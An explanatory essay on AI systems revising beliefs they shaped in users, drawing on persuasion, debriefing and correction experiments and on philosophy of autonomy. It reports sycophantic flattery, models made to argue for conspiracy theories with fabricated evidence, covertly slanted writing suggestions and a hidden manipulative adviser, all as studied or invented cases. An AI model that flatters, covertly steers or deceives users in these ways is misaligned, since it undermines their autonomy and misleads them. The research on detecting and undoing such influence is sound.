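# User autonomy and consent when an AI tries to revise beliefs it previously shaped

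## What it means for an AI to revise a belief it shaped

People who use AI assistants such as ChatGPT come to believe some of what they read. Some of what they believe is false, and some is accurate enough, or a matter of opinion, but slanted. An AI-induced belief is one that a person holds, or holds more strongly, because of what an AI system said or suggested. If the system or the company behind it later finds that such a belief rests on a mistake, or on influence that nobody intended, it can leave the person alone, tell them what happened, or try to change their mind again. Very few people have written directly about which of these it should do, a question of both ethics and product design.

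The events run in this order:

1. A user and an AI system have an exchange, and the user comes away with a new belief or a firmer one.
2. The exchange ends. The user may act on the belief, repeat it to others, or forget where it came from.
3. Somebody discovers a fault. A user complains, a newer model gives a different answer, or the developer checks the old model and finds that its suggestions leaned one way.
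4. Somebody decides whether to go back to the user, and with what message.

The discovery at step 3 can concern an error or an influence. An error is a false claim, which anyone can check against the facts. An influence is a change the system made in what a person thinks, and it may have moved them towards the truth. A developer may know only that users of a slanted assistant shifted on average, without knowing whether any particular user did.

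*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) sets out three conditions under which a person has handed the forming of a belief over to an AI. The belief must depend on the system's output, the person must reason from it or act on it, and it must persist and keep guiding what they do. Such a belief can then alter others connected to it. In one of the paper's examples, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. The chatbot has told her nothing false, but she keeps going there and slowly comes to see herself as a Waitrose shopper. Left to her own views, she might have picked a cheaper shop. The paper is a conceptual analysis, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

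The influence in step 1 can be unintended, which is why it interests alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want. They call a change that a system causes but its task did not require a side effect, such as a robot knocking over a vase as it crosses a room. A changed belief can also be a side effect. *Artificial Influence* (2023) defines AI persuasion as AI systems altering their users' beliefs, and leaves out intent because it is hard to say whether a system has any. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the chatbot LaMDA was sentient, although Google did not want to convince him. Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts a person sees next, raise a related worry, because a system scored on clicks might do better by making its users more predictable. Researchers at Berkeley found shifts of this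 general kind in simulated users, but when they published, it was unclear whether real systems cause them. Some alignment researchers have proposed penalising systems for the effects they leave behind, which could give a system a reason to reverse a change of mind it had caused.

### Four cases

The situations that fit this sequence differ a good deal, as four invented cases show.

A woman who takes a prescribed blood thinner asks an assistant whether she can add ibuprofen for a sore knee. The assistant answers that the two drugs are safe together, but the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. She closes the chat and starts taking the ibuprofen as well. Two weeks later, the developer finds the fault.

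An assistant falsely tells a user that spinach has ten times as much iron as any other leafy vegetable. The user has no shortage of iron and eats spinach because he likes it. The claim's only effect on what he does is a remark he makes at dinner.

*The essay case.* A student is writing an essay on whether her city should charge drivers to enter the centre. Her writing assistant suggests ways to finish her sentences. The suggestions favour the charge, though none is false. She starts out undecided and ends up in favour. The developer later tests the assistant and finds that its suggestions favour the charge.

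A man with no mathematical training spends weeks discussing an idea about prime numbers with an assistant, which praises it in every reply. Convinced that he has made a breakthrough, he tells his family, writes to professors and begins to think about leaving his job. The idea does not work, and the assistant's developer later concludes that the assistant was flattering its users, a fault researchers call sycophancy.

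The medicine case is the only one in which someone is in physical danger while the developer deliberates. The medicine and iron cases each involve one false sentence to retract. The essay case involves a hundred small suggestions that all favor the same view, with no single false sentence to retract, and the student's view may well be sensible. The discovery case contains false statements, but the belief they produced is partly about the man himself, and he has already staked something on it. Under the three conditions that Guingrich and colleagues give, the belief about spinach scarcely counts as offloaded because so little follows from it. The belief in the breakthrough meets all three and has begun to affect the man's other plans.

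### Retraction, disclosure and persuasion

"Correcting" someone can refer to at least three different kinds of message. A retraction withdraws an earlier claim without arguing for a new one. In the medicine case, it might read: "I told you that these two drugs are safe together. I withdraw that." A disclosure of influence describes how the system affected the user: "The model that answered you tended to reassure people who asked about their medicines." Psychologists call it debriefing when they tell participants after an experiment how they were misled or influenced. Corrective persuasion tries to move the user to a different belief through evidence or argument. The system would explain how the two drugs act on the blood, cite the guidance, respond to the thought that two weeks have passed without trouble, and press the woman to ring her pharmacist.

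Retraction, disclosure and persuasion differ most clearly in what counts as success. A retraction or disclosure succeeds once the user has received and understood it, whatever she goes on to think. If the student in the essay case reads "my suggestions leaned towards the charge", thinks it over and still favours the charge, nothing has gone wrong. An attempt at persuasion, however, fails if the user does not change her mind. Whoever makes the attempt has already chosen what she should believe and may be tempted to keep trying until she believes it.

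Real messages mix these elements. In the medicine case, a bare retraction would leave the woman unsure whether the drugs are dangerous together or the assistant simply does not know, so a sender who cared about her would add a warning. A disclosure can also nudge. Telling the student that the suggestions favoured the charge invites her to discount her present view, perhaps by too much. In the discovery case, the sender might withdraw the praise, explain that the model flattered people, or go through the man's argument and point to the line where it fails. After weeks of detailed encouragement, he could dismiss either of the first two messages. The line-by-line refutation is harder to dismiss, but it also comes closest to repeating the original relationship, because the assistant is again telling him what his work is worth. Experiments can test how well any of these messages dislodges a belief,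 but whether the law obliges anyone to send one is a separate question.

### During the conversation and after it

An assistant that notices its mistake while the user is still there can simply correct it, because the user is waiting for the best answer available and the correction is part of that answer. Some products now routinely do something close to this. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the GPT-6 model introduced in October 2026 can start answering while it is still working on the question and add further findings without another prompt, so a later finding may well amend an earlier line.

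Re-contact, by contrast, is a message the user did not ask for, sent after the exchange it concerns has ended. She may be at work, asleep, or using a shared phone, where other people could learn about her health from a message about blood thinners. She may also have forgotten the conversation, and then the message has to repeat the false claim to withdraw it.

Some awkward cases fall between the two. Suppose the woman in the medicine case comes back a month later to ask for a soup recipe, and the assistant begins its reply by correcting what it told her about her drugs. This is re-contact because she did not ask about them, but she did start the conversation, and the interruption is much milder than a text message at night. If she asks whether last month's advice was right, she has requested the correction, so it is not re-contact. She might also ask the same question again and get the opposite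 answer, with no mention that the answer has changed. Her belief may well change too, but she has received neither a retraction nor a disclosure, and she may not learn that she spent a month at risk.

### Why the question has become practical

Early chatbots started each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. In April 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory for details that users could ask it to keep, and a year later it let the model draw on past chats too. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the system that followed in 2026, in which a background process goes through many conversations and maintains a summary of the user. The process revises the summary as time passes, for example by changing a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore into one about a past trip. OpenAI says it developed the system to work for hundreds of millions of users and over several years.

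OpenAI's examples of what ChatGPT remembers are mostly facts about the user, such as which camera they own or that they are vegetarian. To correct an earlier answer, a developer instead needs a record of what the assistant said. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that memory does not keep every detail of every conversation, but the chats themselves stay in the user's history until the user deletes them, even with memory switched off. In the medicine case, the wrong answer is therefore probably still in the woman's account, while the summary may hold nothing about it. Health details are especially uncertain. *Your Year with ChatGPT* says that OpenAI trains the model not to remember them unless the user explicitly asks, but the memory help page cautions that sensitive information can appear in memory if a user shares it. To find everyone who received the bad advice, a developer might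 have to search old chats, and some users would object to the search more than to the message.

Assistants have also begun to initiate conversations. OpenAI launched Pulse in September 2025 with the line "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation" (*Introducing ChatGPT Pulse*, 2025). Pulse did research overnight based on users' past chats and gave Pro subscribers the results in the morning. The company later announced that it would retire Pulse, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* directs people who want a daily briefing to scheduled tasks, which they set up by asking for them.

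OpenAI has continued to develop AI that contacts users unprompted. On 29 September 2026 it introduced "dots", always-on agents that keep working between conversations, and on 28 October it began a small test, limited to Pro subscribers in the United States, in which a dot texts its owner on its own initiative with updates that may be relevant. Meta also announced a personal agent, Muse, that September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) shows it recalling friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as more proactive and long-running than typical chatbots. Users can adjust how proactive it is, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said at a company event that he expects "constantly running proactive AI"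 to be the next phase of the industry's products, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees "proactive AI" as the next big phase*. The companies promote these features for briefings, errands and reminders, but an agent could also use them to tell a user that an answer was mistaken.

When a developer replaces one model with another, the answer to a given question can change for everyone at nearly the same time. OpenAI released GPT-6 to paying ChatGPT users on 7 October 2026 and began extending it to free users the next day. Guingrich and colleagues argue that because millions of people rely on a handful of models, an update to one of them could shift beliefs in a single direction across a whole population, though they do not measure this effect. People who ask after an update get the new answer, but those who asked before it keep the old belief unless they happen to ask again.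 If one in 100,000 of a developer's 200 million users had asked about the two drugs in the medicine case, the developer would have 2,000 people to consider, most of whom it could reach, and its decision would be a policy applied to all of them.

### Autonomy and consent

Two ideas from moral philosophy bear on that choice. The first is autonomy, which means self-government. People are autonomous in their beliefs to the extent that they decide what to think by weighing reasons as they see them, without someone else bypassing their judgment. They can still rely on others, since most of what anyone knows comes from teachers, books and friends. Feeling independent is a poor guide to autonomy, because, as Guingrich and colleagues point out, a belief can depend on an AI's output even when the person feels they decided freely. The student in the essay case would probably say that she had made up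 her own mind.

Respect for autonomy can count both for and against going back to correct a belief. The woman in the medicine case cannot manage her own health on a false answer, and a retraction gives her information she needs to decide. But the retraction is also a second intervention in her thinking by the party that misled her, at a time that party chose. The weight of each consideration depends on the stakes and on which message the developer sends.

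Consent makes it acceptable for another party to do something they would otherwise have no right to do. On the usual account, the person must understand what they are agreeing to, be capable of deciding, and agree freely, and the permission covers only what they agreed to. That last condition matters a great deal for assistants, because a user can agree to chat, to have the assistant store facts, to receive messages that it starts, to hear about old mistakes, or to let it argue with them, and agreeing to one of these does not mean agreeing to the next. For example, OpenAI explained that Pulse could read a user's Gmail and calendar in the background only after the user had switched on a setting labelled "Allow proactive activity". Turning off ChatGPT's memory does not stop what OpenAI calls limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI does not list correcting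 old answers among these uses, though some people might think the medicine case qualifies.

Consent also implies that a person can refuse, and that the refusal holds. ChatGPT users can select "Don't mention this again" for a remembered item, which OpenAI says reduces later references to it but leaves the original source in place. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) inspected the code and instructions of twelve open-source projects, including four AI companions and four task assistants. In many of these systems, a timer starts the model while the user is away, and the model then chooses whether to message them. Some projects enforce a user's refusal in code, while others only add it to the model's instructions, which the model may not follow. The researchers did not run the systems, so they cannot say how often a refusal fails, but they note that a user could not tell from the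 conversation which method was in use.

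## Whether AI-induced beliefs can be reversed

Contacting a user again about a belief the AI shaped makes more sense if the message can reverse the AI's influence. Several research groups have tested whether it can by letting an AI system shift people's beliefs, telling them what happened, and measuring their beliefs afterward. The results conflict. In one set of experiments, a correction moved people's beliefs back past their starting point. In another, telling people about the influence made no measurable difference.

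### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Psychologists were studying failed debriefings decades before today's AI assistants appeared. In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard described experiments in which people tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones and then received random feedback on how well they had done. Even after the experimenters fully explained that the feedback was random, people who had been told they did well still rated their ability higher than people who had been told they did badly. This is belief perseverance, in which people keep a belief after the evidence for it is gone. A common explanation is that people find their own reasons for what they have been told. Someone told that she is good at judging the notes may remember that friends confide in her, and still treat that memory as evidence of her ability after learning that her score was random.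 In the experiments, debriefing worked better when it also explained how such beliefs persist.

The related continued influence effect is people's tendency to keep reasoning from a false claim after an explicit retraction. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, trace it to work on rumour and memory. Later reviews found that even detailed corrections rarely remove the effect, and that people need another explanation to replace the false claim. The woman in the medicine case could accept that her two drugs are unsafe together and still blame a bruise on bumping into a table.

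### Rebutting false claims one at a time

A language model might do better than a printed correction because it can answer the specific claims a person has read. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tried this in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 chatted for a few minutes with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against the theory, then rated it again.

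Everyone who had heard the case for their theory then went through a two-stage correction. First they read a notice that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood this. Then they talked with a fresh copy of a model that had the full transcript of the first conversation, including the hidden instructions to persuade, and was tasked with finding and rebutting each false claim. Afterwards they rated the theory a third time.

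Study 1 had 1,092 participants and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Belief in the conspiracy theory started at an average of 55. The model that argued for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and the correction then lowered it by 19.2, leaving it 5.8 points below where it started. (Some of these averages adjust for people's starting belief, so they do not add up exactly.) In Study 2, 814 people talked to the ordinary GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. Belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 15.4 after the correction, ending 3.2 points below where it started.

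Study 4 replaced the persuader with four newer models, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but kept GPT-4o as the corrector. The correction again reversed the effect of the persuasion, so a model can correct persuasion by a different company's model. The researchers also gave the corrective conversation to participants who had heard the case against the theory they believed. Those participants' lowered belief stayed low, so the correction did not simply cancel whatever the first conversation had done.

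Averages do not show how far individual participants moved. One participant in Study 2 initially put the chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour at 49 per cent. That estimate rose to 99 per cent after GPT-4o argued for the theory with fabricated evidence, then fell to 10 per cent after a second conversation in which the model explained, among other things, that aircraft trails are condensation.

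These effects are large, but the setting was favourable. Participants had been undecided a few minutes earlier, and they gave their last rating straight after the correction, so the experiments do not show whether it lasted a week. Earlier work by several of the same researchers found that AI conversations against conspiracy theories had lasting effects, but no AI had first persuaded those participants to believe the theory. The experiments also had no group that received only the notice and no group that received no correction, so how much each part contributed is unknown. Someone who has just confirmed that an AI probably misled them might also report a low belief to avoid looking gullible. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that participants in online experiments rarely change their answers to please the researchers, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

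A further limit is that the corrector looked for false claims, yet most of what the models said in favour of the theories in the first three studies was accurate. In Study 1, about a quarter of the checkable claims were clearly false. In Study 3, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, and it still raised belief by 4.6 points, partly by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A point-by-point rebuttal has little to correct when every point is true, as in the essay case, where the assistant never said anything false.

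### Telling writers that their assistant was biased

Two experiments with 2,582 participants closely resemble the essay case. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues first reported them in a 2024 preprint, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, and *Science Advances* published them in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the experiments worked.

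In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set to favour testing. It offered phrases of about 24 words, which the writers could accept. Others read the same arguments as a list before writing, and a control group wrote with no help. On a five-point scale, people who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone do not account for the shift.

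The second experiment tested whether telling people about the AI assistant's bias would reduce its effect on their opinions. The researchers asked 1,097 people for their views weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, votes for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant was again biased towards one side, and the participants' opinions shifted in that direction. Some participants read a warning about the bias before they started writing, and others learned of it immediately after they finished. Neither message reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American.

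Most participants who saw the biased suggestions thought them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had affected their thinking. Someone who is told afterwards that the assistant swayed people has to reconcile that with her own memory of weighing the matter and reaching a view.

The experiment could have missed a small reduction because it spread its participants over four topics and several conditions. It also cannot distinguish people who think the question through again and keep their new opinion from people who don't reconsider because they are sure they were never swayed, since both would give the same answer on a five-point scale.

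### Why the results differ

Costello and colleagues changed beliefs about alleged facts through conversation and then argued with people about those claims. Williams-Ceci and colleagues changed opinions on policy through writing and then sent a notice. Because the two sets of experiments differ in so many ways, comparing them can suggest explanations but not test them.

One possible explanation is how specific the correction was. From a notice of bias, a reader learns that something is wrong with her view, but not which of her reasons to give up. A rebuttal identifies the claim, explains why it is false and offers something to believe instead, an approach that research on the continued influence effect would support.

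Experiments on messages that people see before or during a conversation lend this some support. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without a disclosure, the chatbot shifted people's views by 12.6 points out of 100. A prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated did not reduce the shift, which was 13.1 points. When the label came with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

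More detailed disclosures had a larger effect in an experiment that Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) report in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They asked 488 people to seek advice from a model that was secretly steering them towards something harmful, such as taking big risks with their money. After the model's third reply, about half of them saw an interface that marked the manipulative phrases, named each tactic, and explained how it might affect the reader and what hidden aim it could serve. People who saw these explanations moved 78 per cent less towards the model's aim than people who did not.

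Both experiments mainly show how to resist influence while it is happening. Smith and colleagues' interface also marked replies that people had already read, so it may have reversed some persuasion as well as prevented some, but the two effects can't be separated in this design. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' early warning had no effect, even though people received it in time to prevent influence. The instructions and tactics that helped in the other experiments may have given people something specific to look for.

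Vague warnings sometimes work. In the three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified items with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. In one experiment, a general warning that the AI could be wrong led them to follow its biased suggestions less often. In another, a general warning did not stop them from following bad suggestions, but it made them less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they later worked alone. An alert person can check a classification because it has a right answer, but someone who has just written an essay on the death penalty may find nothing to check her opinion against, even if she is equally alert.

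Another possible explanation is that people treat an argument they helped to write differently from a claim they only heard. Williams-Ceci and colleagues consider three ways this could work. The student in the essay case might adjust her opinion to fit what she has written, because the mismatch is uncomfortable. She might read her own essay and infer that she must favour the charge. Or the arguments for it might come to mind more easily because she has just spent an hour with them. In all three cases, the support for her new view comes from her own words or memory, and a notice about the assistant's bias does not affect that support.

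Interviews with writers are consistent with this. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. As they reworked its text, they built its framing into their own tone, experiences and reasoning. The paper does not claim to show cause and effect. *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022) describes people who reviewed films with a biased system and mostly didn't notice the bias until the researchers told them. One then realised that the system had suggested nothing negative about the film. Another had noticed the negative suggestions but treated them as evidence, assuming the system knew the film was bad. A third at first thought the film was not so bad, but said that by the end "I found the reason why it was bad." Telling that writer about the bias would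 not remove the reason, much as the debriefing did not in the 1975 experiments.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues' first experiment provides evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. About 30 per cent of the people who used the assistant accepted none of its words, yet their opinions also shifted. Their essays contained no AI sentences from which they could have drawn conclusions. However, they wrote with the suggestions in front of them, which may be enough to change what comes to mind.

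Part of the contrast may have a third explanation. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' experiments as false, so a corrector could usually argue for a definite answer. But facts alone don't settle whether a city should charge drivers. On that question, a corrector could show the student the arguments that the assistant left out and let her judge. The published accounts of the writing experiments describe a warning and a debriefing, but they don't mention showing participants the omitted arguments.

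A company that admits its assistant leaned one way may make the assistant's later attempts to correct users' beliefs less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions, and it persuaded them less when they had first read that it was politically biased. Costello and colleagues' participants did change their minds after reading that an AI had probably deceived them, but that notice did not describe the AI as politically biased.

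The other problem is finding out what to disclose. Smith and colleagues' interface could name each tactic because it had access to the plan the manipulative model wrote before each reply. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an automated classifier hardly agreed with them at all. Costello and colleagues' corrector likewise had the instructions that told the first model to mislead. A developer whose assistant unintentionally slanted its answers has no such plan or instructions, only old chats and perhaps an estimate of the average slant.

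### Who delivers the correction

The choice of who sends a correction affects more than the belief in question. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a friendly bot that asked about their day and their favourite food and shared some preferences of its own. Drew then made a false claim about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, a third of the participants read a correction on a webpage, a third received it from an expert bot called Dr Kerry, and a third received it from Drew itself. Drew asked them why they believed the claim, gave evidence against it and invited them to reconsider, which is corrective persuasion and goes well beyond a retraction.

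All three corrections lowered belief, by 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale, and the differences between them were too small to distinguish from chance. The tests covered about 102 people, so they could detect only fairly large differences. When the error is a single false fact, a webpage that identifies the error and gives the truth seems to work about as well as a conversation. Such a page would probably be enough in the iron case.

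Drew's reputation did differ between the groups. People who heard the correction from Drew rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in each of the other groups, and ratings of its expertise showed a similar gap. Some of them took the correction as a sign of honesty. In the group that heard from Dr Kerry, one participant decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie." Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction left Drew's credibility undamaged. Since participants rated Drew only at the end, the safer conclusion is that its credibility was higher after self-correction than after an outside correction, though it may still have lost some trust.

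Attachment also mattered in the group where Drew corrected itself. People there who had confided more in Drew changed their belief more, with a correlation of 0.38. The other two groups showed practically no such link. The result comes from a few dozen people, and they chose how much to confide, so people who open up to a chatbot may also differ from others in how readily they accept correction from one. Sen and Lee nevertheless advise designers to treat small talk and personal exchanges as groundwork for "future repair and persuasion".

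A bond that makes a true correction more effective would presumably do the same for a mistaken correction or an advertisement. In Costello and colleagues' pooled data, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions. A company could therefore cite safety to justify making its assistant more endearing, and end up with users it can more easily persuade of anything. The users who confided most would be the most exposed, though they didn't share their hobbies or worries to make themselves easier to correct.

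Refusing to use the bond can also leave a false belief uncorrected. The man in the discovery case may not accept from a webpage or a stranger that his proof fails, and the assistant may be the only source he will listen to. But he listens to it because it flattered him, so a correction that works through his attachment relies on the same misplaced trust it is meant to correct.

Drew's correction also gave people a new belief about Drew. One participant said it showed that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong," but the researchers had scripted both the error and the correction. The same misunderstanding can arise with real assistants. If a developer finds a fault and has the assistant announce it in the first person, users may believe the assistant can catch its own mistakes, and so check its next answer less carefully.

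### Choices people keep after a debriefing

Ratings on a scale have no consequences for the people who give them, so it helps to study what people do when something is at stake. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 keen readers choose an e-book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books near the top, 22 per cent picked one, compared with 61 per cent of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them.

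Participants could then keep their book or swap it for a dollar, and between 30 and 39 per cent kept it. A debriefing then revealed the experiment's purpose and which books the system had promoted, and everyone chose again. The share who kept their book barely changed among people who had used the search engine. It fell by 3.2 percentage points in the group where the chatbot had merely shown sponsored books first, and by about 5 points in each of the three groups where it had actively promoted them. The debriefing therefore had some effect, which Salvi and colleagues had not expected, but most people who had kept their book kept it again.

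People in one of those three groups had read a warning beforehand that the chatbot would promote certain products, and had seen the word "Sponsored" beside those products. More than half still chose a sponsored book, and the share who kept their book fell by the same 5 points after the debriefing. Being told afterwards what the chatbot had been doing evidently affected them more than knowing that a book was sponsored.

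People could have good reasons to keep their book after the debriefing, so not every kept book is a failure of the debriefing. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average no worse than the others, and a reader who learns how she came to choose a novel may reasonably still want to read it. Swapping a book doesn't always undo the influence, either. Someone who gives up a book she would have enjoyed, because she dislikes having been steered, has let the influence change her decision a second time. The figures also include people who had chosen a book that nobody promoted. The experiment measures how many people change their minds after a disclosure, which is little evidence of how many should.

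### What a correction leaves behind

Correcting one belief does not appear to prepare people for the next false claim. Rani and colleagues asked people to judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fabricated, and 67 participants completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items without it. Their accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points with the chatbot. Their accuracy on the new items fell by 15.3 points from the first session to the last, almost entirely because they failed to spot more of the fabricated ones.

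The study had no comparison group that went without the chatbot, so boredom or fatigue may explain part of the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell much less, and that smaller drop could be due to chance. The safest interpretation is that a month of corrections taught people nothing they could use without the chatbot. The corrections were unusually reliable because the researchers had removed in advance every item the chatbot got wrong. A user whose assistant has already misled her has less reason to rely on it, but a persuasive correction may make her rely on it more.

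A correction can leave part of an AI's original influence in place even when it lowers belief below its starting level. In Costello and colleagues' Study 1, people were randomly assigned to hear either only the case against their theory or the case for it followed by a correction. Belief ended 12.1 points below its starting level in the first group and 5.8 points below in the second. The gap of about six points may be a remnant of the first conversation, or it may arise because the corrector had the narrower task of rebutting particular claims, not the whole theory. In either case, a person can end up more sceptical than she was at the start but less sceptical than if the same model had only argued against the theory. Whether the correction should count as undoing the AI's influence depends on whether the baseline is her initial belief or the belief she would have held if the AI had never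 argued for the theory.

It is even harder to tell whether a correction reverses changes in related beliefs. The models that argued for one conspiracy theory also raised people's belief in others that nobody had mentioned, as Guingrich and colleagues' account of connected beliefs would predict. The researchers measured those other beliefs before and after the first conversation, but after the correction they measured only belief in the theory that people had discussed.

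A correction is a second influence, so it does not simply return a person to the state she was in before the first. It also gives her new evidence, a new impression of the assistant and sometimes a new view of the whole subject. If the developer in the medicine case writes to the woman about her blood thinner, she will probably stop taking ibuprofen with it. She may also grow wary of painkillers that her pharmacist would recommend, or decide that an assistant that admits its mistakes must be right about everything else.

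## Whether an AI-induced belief belongs to the person who holds it

Suppose the developer in the essay case now knows that its assistant leaned towards the charge, and the student is still in favour. One reason for leaving her alone is that the view is now hers. The argument runs:

1. A belief that a person holds and endorses is her own.
2. Nobody may set out to alter what is a person's own without her permission.
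3. So the developer, and the assistant acting for it, may not set out to alter the belief without her permission.

The conclusion rules out corrective persuasion but does not clearly rule out a retraction or a disclosure. It would still protect many beliefs, including the dangerous one in the medicine case, so a lot depends on what "her own" means. Philosophers who write about ownership in this sense look for the relation that makes an attitude express where a person stands, so that she is answerable for it.

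### Endorsing a belief

Most of their work concerns desires. One smoker craves a cigarette and wishes the craving did not move her to smoke, while another has the same craving and is happy to act on it. Harry Frankfurt explained the difference in terms of second-order volitions, which are desires about which of one's desires should lead to action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), he also required the person to endorse the desire wholeheartedly. This is a structural account of ownership, because ownership depends only on how a person's attitudes fit together now, not on how she acquired them. If the account also held for beliefs, premise 1 would be true and the assistant's part in the essay case would be irrelevant.

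The test is too easy for beliefs to pass. People often disapprove of their own desires, but it is harder to disapprove of your own belief, because to believe that two drugs are safe together is already to take it as true that they are. It can happen. A nervous flyer, for example, may judge that the plane is safe and still half believe it will crash. But the woman in the medicine case would endorse her belief, and so would almost anyone who holds almost any belief. Ownership of this kind is so common that it gives a belief little protection.

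Wanting to have an attitude also matters differently for desires and beliefs. On Frankfurt's account, a smoker who decides she is glad of her craving has helped to make it hers. The man in the discovery case very much wants his proof to work, but that wish is no reason to think it does, and his family can reasonably be suspicious of his belief because of it.

Structural accounts also face an older objection. If someone has manipulated a person's desires, the same manipulation may have shaped her judgement of those desires. Any further judgement she uses to check that one could have been manipulated too, and so on without end. In the essay case, the student's opinion that she weighed the question fairly rests on the same arguments her assistant showed her.

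### How the belief arose

Historical accounts try to stop the regress by asking how the person came to have the attitude. John Christman proposed one in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), while accepting that no person is self-made. Under his conditions, as quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

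Christman came to think his focus on desires had been too narrow. In his reply to Mele, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), he hoped his model would also cover values, character traits and "many other cognitive and psychological states". Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, likewise describes Christman's model as covering how a person acquired her beliefs.

Whether the student would have resisted if she had watched her opinion form depends on what she noticed. Any one suggestion would have looked like a fair point, and she would probably have let it pass. If she had noticed that all hundred pointed the same way, she might well have objected. Christman conceded that hypothetical tests like this are a weakness, since irrelevant accidents can affect what a person would have done.

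He raised a second difficulty with the example of someone who loves being able to play the piano but hates the methods of the crotchety teacher who taught her. The difficulty is greater for beliefs. A child who resisted every multiplication drill still owns her belief that seven eights are fifty-six, although on a strict reading she fails Christman's first condition. Whether she liked the lessons doesn't matter, because they were a good way of getting the answer right. A historical test for beliefs should therefore be whether the process gave the person a fair chance of being right. The student could resent her assistant's slant and still think, correctly, that the charge is a good idea.

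*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) retells Mele's later cases, which give the strongest reason to care about history. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he had mixed feelings about torturing animals, and he freely set out to get rid of his misgivings. Sally was one of the kindest people alive until a team of psychologists erased her values one night and gave her Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, reflects, finds that the desire fits everything she now values, and kills him. Both killers endorse what they do, so a structural account has to treat them alike. Many people still judge that Chuck is responsible and Sally is not.

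One explanation is that the psychologists bypassed Sally's capacity to assess her own values and decide whether to keep them. Philosophers who favour this explanation don't claim that bypassing always removes responsibility. Mele imagines Carl, who has sworn off snacks for six months but gets occasional urges that he can resist. If a manipulator used subliminal messages to add one urge a day, and Carl gave in to about one in twenty of these, it would be odd to excuse those snacks but blame him for the ones he ate because of his ordinary urges.

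The essay case lies somewhere between Sally's case and ordinary persuasion. The student read every suggestion and could refuse it, so nothing bypassed her judgement. But the assistant controlled much of the material she was judging, and she didn't know that its selection favoured one side.

Other philosophers explain Sally's case by the presence of a manipulator. Gideon Yaffe argues that someone who wants to instil a way of thinking keeps track of the person and corrects her when she strays from it. Bad luck doesn't correct her, so it leaves her more ways to live. If Yaffe is right, the developer's attempt to help could threaten the student's freedom more than the original slant did, because nobody was steering the slant. A developer would be doing what Yaffe describes if it checked what she believed, wrote again whenever she drifted, and stopped only when she held the approved opinion, but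 not if it sent a single message and left her to think.

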